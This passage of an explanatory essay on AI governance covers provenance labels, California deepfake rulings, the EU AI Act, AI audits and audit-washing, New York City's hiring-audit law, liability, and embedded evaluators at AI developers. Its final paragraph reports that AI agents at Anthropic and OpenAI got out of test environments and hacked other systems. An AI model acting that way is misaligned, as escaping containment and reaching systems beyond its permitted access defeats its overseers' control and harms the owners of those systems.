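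Some of the side effects may come from bad design. The label "AI-generated" gives viewers little information, so they infer the rest. Research shows that a label's wording, placement and appearance all change what people take it to mean. Starling Lab's *What Should a Nutrition Label for Synthetic Media Say?* (2026) describes a prototype of a standard label meant to tell audiences more about what they are looking at. A label that explained what the AI had changed would at least be harder to mistake for a judgment of the whole post, although nobody has shown that it would solve the problem.

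The evidence supports using labels as a modest aid, mainly for realistic images that people could mistake for records of real events, but not as a guide to what is true.

### Disclosure to experts

Goodman's alternative relies on journalists, researchers and similar institutions to examine detailed edit histories and explain them to everyone else, because she expects that most viewers will never read the records themselves. In the podcast she called this kind of provenance "disclosure to experts" instead of "retail disclosure". An investigative reporter could use a disputed video's edit history to find out who filmed it and whether anyone added something later, which a one-line label would not reveal.

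The roundtable's participants similarly thought that provenance might be more useful to specialists such as librarians, fact-finders and model developers than to the general public. They also expected businesses to adopt it most readily in fields that depend on trusted communications, such as insurance, financial services and online shopping. An insurer, for example, wants to know whether someone has altered a photograph of a damaged car.

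The weak point is the supply of experts. Goodman says that the internet has hollowed out journalism, and that large technology companies have repeatedly supported fact-checkers and then backed away. She therefore argues for investing in these intermediaries as well as in the technology. The public would also have to trust them, and the roundtable's view that people judge content largely by its source suggests that many would trust only the experts they already like.

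Goodman suggests that government could help companies agree on common standards, so that a provenance record made by one firm's camera survives on another firm's platform. It could also set guidelines on where provenance information is needed and what it should contain. And it could ban the removal of provenance data that an author or a system has included, an idea she took from a bill then before legislators. Such a ban would let speakers stay anonymous, since it would not force anyone to add information.

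### Free speech and compelled labels

Forcing people to label their own speech is legally harder, at least in the United States. Goodman and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that a federal court had overturned a California law, AB 2655, for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They appear to have confused AB 2655 with AB 2839, a related law that the same lawsuit challenged.

California's AB 2839 let people sue over deceptive digital content about elections. It exempted parody only if the creator added a disclaimer. Christopher Kohls, who had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody advertisement, challenged the law, and a judge temporarily blocked it on First Amendment grounds in October 2024. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down on 29 August 2025. The disclaimer had to be so large that it could fill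 the whole screen, and the judge wrote that it "would kill the joke". The judge accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but held that it had not chosen the least restrictive way to do so.

AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content. Nine days earlier, the same court had blocked the state from enforcing it against X and Rumble, but for a different reason. According to the *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), the law conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The court expressly did not decide the free-speech claims.

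The correction matters because the two rulings limit different things. The AB 2839 decision makes it risky for a state to compel visible labels on political parody. The AB 2655 decision limits what states can demand of platforms, regardless of what the First Amendment allows. Neither decision ruled on hidden marks that AI developers add to their systems' output, and such marks would not obscure a parody.

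The judge suggested other remedies for the content AB 2839 targets, including defamation suits, a narrower ban on lies about when and where to vote, and crowdsourced corrections such as X's Community Notes. California's expert had argued that political deepfakes spread too fast for the government to counter them. If so, their speed is also a problem for Goodman's experts, who need time to examine a video before they can explain it.

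### The laws now in force

Europe and California have both focused on marking content when a system generates it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act both took effect on 2 August 2026, as AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* explains.

Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must also disclose this visibly, unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity, an exemption that covers a large share of social media users. Systems already on the market had a four-month grace period, which ended on 2 December. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2026 treat cropping as a standard edit, so the misleading photograph in the roundtable's example would need no label. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent markings on deepfakes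 as one way the largest platforms can reduce risks to society, but does not strictly require them.

California's Act (SB 942) requires AI developers to embed marks in the media their systems create. They must also offer a public tool that checks whether their AI made a file, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Why and How to Disclose the Use of AI*. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, comes closer to what Goodman proposed. From 2027, it bars large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data where keeping it is technically feasible. Outsiders could check whether platforms comply by repeating the upload tests that Rijsbosch and colleagues ran.

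## Why is disclosure not enough without audits and enforcement?

The upload tests by Rijsbosch and colleagues were a simple audit. The researchers could publish what they found but couldn't fine a platform that stripped provenance data.

In her work for the NTIA, Goodman said that disclosure alone does not make an AI company accountable. Other people therefore have to verify what the company disclosed, since companies can be mistaken about their own systems and have reasons to overstate how good they are. Someone also has to be able to penalize the company by suing it, fining it or refusing to buy from it.

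### Testing claims and testing systems

Auditors can compare a system with what its maker says about it. If a vendor advertises that its hiring tool predicts job performance equally well for men and women, an auditor can test that claim and give something close to a yes-or-no answer. False advertising is already illegal. In 2015, for example, the Federal Trade Commission took action against sellers of apps that supposedly detected melanoma from phone photographs. But a company can pass this kind of audit by claiming very little. A vendor that promises only to save recruiters time could sell a discriminatory tool and still pass.

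Auditors can instead apply outside criteria, such as whether the tool discriminates unlawfully, no matter what the vendor has claimed. This catches more, but somebody has to choose the criteria. How large a gap between men's and women's scores is too large? The organisations that write technical standards are often reluctant to settle such questions, and may explain how to measure a risk without setting a limit on it. (Their standards can also be expensive to read. Buying the ones that commenters cited to the NTIA would have cost more than $1,700.)

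The NTIA thinks auditors should at least check a company's claims about performance, limitations and internal controls, and should also apply criteria that a broad range of people helped to set.

### How audits go wrong

A weak audit can be worse than none, because it lets a company claim scrutiny it never really faced. Goodman and Julia Tréhu called this "audit-washing" in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022) and returned to the subject in a law journal article, *Algorithmic Auditing* (2023). They argue that anyone who calls for an audit should specify who will conduct it, what they will examine, why, and how.

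A company's own staff can see everything and fix problems before release, but outsiders have little reason to believe the staff's conclusions. A hired auditor may be more credible, though the company still pays for the audit. HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics then questioned the auditors' independence and how much of the product they had examined. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

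The scope of an audit matters as much as who conducts it. An auditor who examines only a hiring tool's code will not learn how recruiters use its scores, when they overrule them, or what managers asked the developers to optimise. A tool can also pass laboratory tests but fail with real applicants.

The purpose of an audit determines what counts as passing, and a shared method lets people compare one audit with another. The German Marshall Fund paper illustrates the first point with the Federal Trade Commission's privacy settlements, which often require a company to hire an outside assessor. The assessor checks whether the company meets its own goals, not an independent standard. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, even though courts had ruled against the company several times during the same period. Some of those rulings suggested that it had broken wiretapping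 law.

Even a tough audit can achieve little without enforcement. In 2020, auditors Facebook had hired under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups published a highly critical 89-page report on the company. Rashad Robinson, president of the campaign group Color of Change, said that without action the recommendations were "a road map without a vehicle". Facebook promised to adopt more of the recommendations but not all of them, and nobody could make it do more.

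The Netherlands Court of Audit answered most of Goodman and Tréhu's questions more clearly when it examined nine government algorithms in 2022. It used a published framework covering management, data, privacy, security and ethics, and its auditors read documents, interviewed staff and watched the systems in use. Only three of the nine passed. But these were government auditors examining government agencies, and a private company might share much less.

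### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of Goodman's argument because it combines disclosure, an audit and a penalty. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers in the city that use automated tools to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023 and can fine employers up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

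The auditor mostly calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool advances 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 / 50 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the ratio would give rejected applicants useful evidence for a discrimination claim.

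Goodman and Tréhu discussed the law in only one sentence of their German Marshall Fund paper, before it took effect. They described it as imposing fines for biased systems as well as undisclosed ones, which made it sound stronger than it turned out to be.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because employers have considerable discretion over whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that decides its recruiters' judgment matters more can publish nothing, and outsiders can't distinguish it from one that doesn't use AI or one that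 is ignoring the law. Nearly all the posted audits showed ratios above 0.8, perhaps because the tools were fair or because employers with worse results didn't publish them.

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and, in December 2025, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

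In a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office wrote that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The employers that complied least were therefore the hardest to catch. The department can't rely on complaints to find them, since applicants often don't know the software is being used. It needs information that employers don't control, such as the customer lists of companies that sell hiring tools. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

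Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, require notice of AI use in employment decisions and prohibit discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A 2021 proposal in Washington, DC combined a similar ban with yearly audits, five years of records and annual reports to the attorney general. Goodman and Tréhu thought companies might safely audit themselves under that proposal because civil rights law already defined discrimination. New York, by contrast, required an independent auditor but set no penalty for a bad result.

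### Who should pay for the harm?

Once a problem is verified, courts, regulators or customers can impose consequences. An audit can give a victim the evidence to sue, and can help a careful company defend itself. Regulators can do more than issue fines. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has made companies destroy algorithms built with unlawfully obtained data. But Goodman told the Center for AI Policy that many regulators lack staff, technical skills and computing power, so she favours a pool of expertise that federal agencies can share.

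The NTIA's model for markets is Energy Star, the American label for products that meet strict energy-efficiency requirements. Shoppers can use the label to reward efficient refrigerators without understanding how they work. A trusted certificate could similarly help an employer choose an AI hiring tool, although it would do less for applicants.

The NTIA left open how developers and deployers should share liability. Speaking for herself, Goodman told the Center for AI Policy that deployers should bear most of it because they understand the risks of a particular use much better. Developers would mainly have to provide standard disclosures and access. Developers like to compare their models to electricity, which can light a house or set off explosives. Goodman suggested chemicals as another comparison, since the law places some limited duties on chemical manufacturers.

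She also made exceptions. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers may have to act once it knows customers are misusing it, because it can cut them off. It loses that control if it releases the model for anyone to download. A company that runs its own chatbot could be liable as its deployer.

There is a good case for holding developers liable more often. An employer can stop using a biased tool but usually can't retrain the model inside it, while the developer can fix the fault for every customer at once. If developers only have to disclose defects, they may find it cheaper to warn customers than to make repairs. The Future Society, a nonprofit, told the NTIA that developers, deployers and auditors should share liability so that all of them have a reason to be careful. Anthropic warned that making developers solely responsible for every harm could hinder progress, but that objection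 doesn't apply to shared liability.

American courts have begun to consider the question. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue a claim against Workday, a software company, as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. Goodman's rule works well when a deployer misuses a sound tool, but it is less convincing when the tool was already faulty when the deployer bought it.

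### Which audits should be compulsory?

The NTIA's compulsory evaluations would cover some systems that pose a high risk to people's rights or safety. Certain systems would need to be evaluated before release and again while in use. The agency also suggested considering whether companies in fields such as health care and finance should have to prove their claims before releasing a high-risk system.

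The NTIA accepted that auditing every high-risk system might not yet be feasible. In 2022 Rumman Chowdhury, then at Twitter, estimated that there were only 10 to 20 reputable auditing firms. The US Chamber of Commerce told the NTIA that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, though other commenters thought this modest compared with the cost of developing the system. Strict independence rules could shrink the supply of auditors further, while loose ones would invite audit washing. The NTIA proposed delaying some requirements but not abandoning them, because a legal duty to get an audit would encourage more people to become auditors.

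### Banks, drugs and company accounts

England first required financial audits of companies in the mid-19th century, when auditors had no organised profession, uniform standards or required training. The United States made audited accounts compulsory for public companies after the crash of 1929. In the system that emerged, private bodies wrote standards that regulators then adopted, so investors could compare companies. Goodman told the Center for AI Policy that financial audits are useful to the market because they make this comparison possible.

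Enron's financial auditors did not prevent its collapse, and in 2002 Congress created a board to oversee auditors. Financial auditors can be liable to third parties when they miss false statements. Goodman and Tréhu worry that AI auditors facing the same liability without clear standards would be too cautious to say anything useful.

Her second model is the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a drug before anyone can sell it. Goodman doubts that most AI should need such approval. She is more interested in its side effect of forcing drug companies to find out how their products worked and then disclose what they learned. A rule that blocks a sale until the seller has done the tests could fill the gaps that Brauneis and Goodman found in local governments' records, which an ordinary disclosure rule couldn't do.

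Goodman looks to bank supervision as an example for overseeing the largest proprietary models, which may pose unpredictable risks to the whole economy or society. Bank supervisors exchange confidential information with a bank while it is operating, and can step in before it fails without waiting for a published report or a lawsuit.

### Objections to audits and transparency

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2023 that audits should not be the main response to harmful AI because they entrench the industry's power. Companies often control what auditors can access, and may treat a pass as permission to carry on. With two other groups, AI Now proposed instead requiring companies to prove that their products are not harmful before releasing them.

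Goodman and Tréhu concede in the German Marshall Fund paper that auditing a hiring tool based on pseudoscience may make it look respectable when nobody should be using it, and that companies may treat the auditor's standard as the most they need to do. The NTIA agreed with AI Now that companies should bear the burden of proof, but it thought that certifying every AI system in advance would be impractical and that compulsory licences could protect big companies from smaller rivals. Audits don't prevent a government from banning a use of AI.

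Other critics think that markets already provide enough accountability. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which promotes limited government, told the NTIA that voluntary codes and industry standards were preferable to regulation. A company that sells bad software risks losing customers, and the 2025 transparency index suggested that business customers can get developers to disclose more. Market pressure works best when the customer suffers the harm and notices it. An employer may be satisfied with a biased hiring tool as long as it fills vacancies, and a company choosing an auditor may prefer a lenient one.

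Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raise a more basic objection in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2016), which lists ten limits of transparency. People may see a problem but have no power to fix it. A company can hide an important fact among thousands of unimportant ones. Readers can see a system's code without understanding what the system does, and the system may change after they have read it. Transparency can also put the burden on individuals to find problems and protect themselves.

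Audits and enforcement answer several of these points, since auditors can interpret information that the public can't and regulators have power that readers lack. But if a developer updates a model every month, a yearly audit will usually describe an old version. This is one reason the NTIA wanted evaluations to continue throughout a system's life.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two leading developers have adopted arrangements that look like Goodman's bank model, though she was not writing about them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with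 METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

In November, METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how quickly the company's AI research was accelerating. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR also lacks the legal authority of a bank examiner, so it can't order Anthropic to do anything.

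The European Commission can now fine the providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and restrict their sale in the European Union. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can't punish the companies under the Act for the serious incidents they disclosed.
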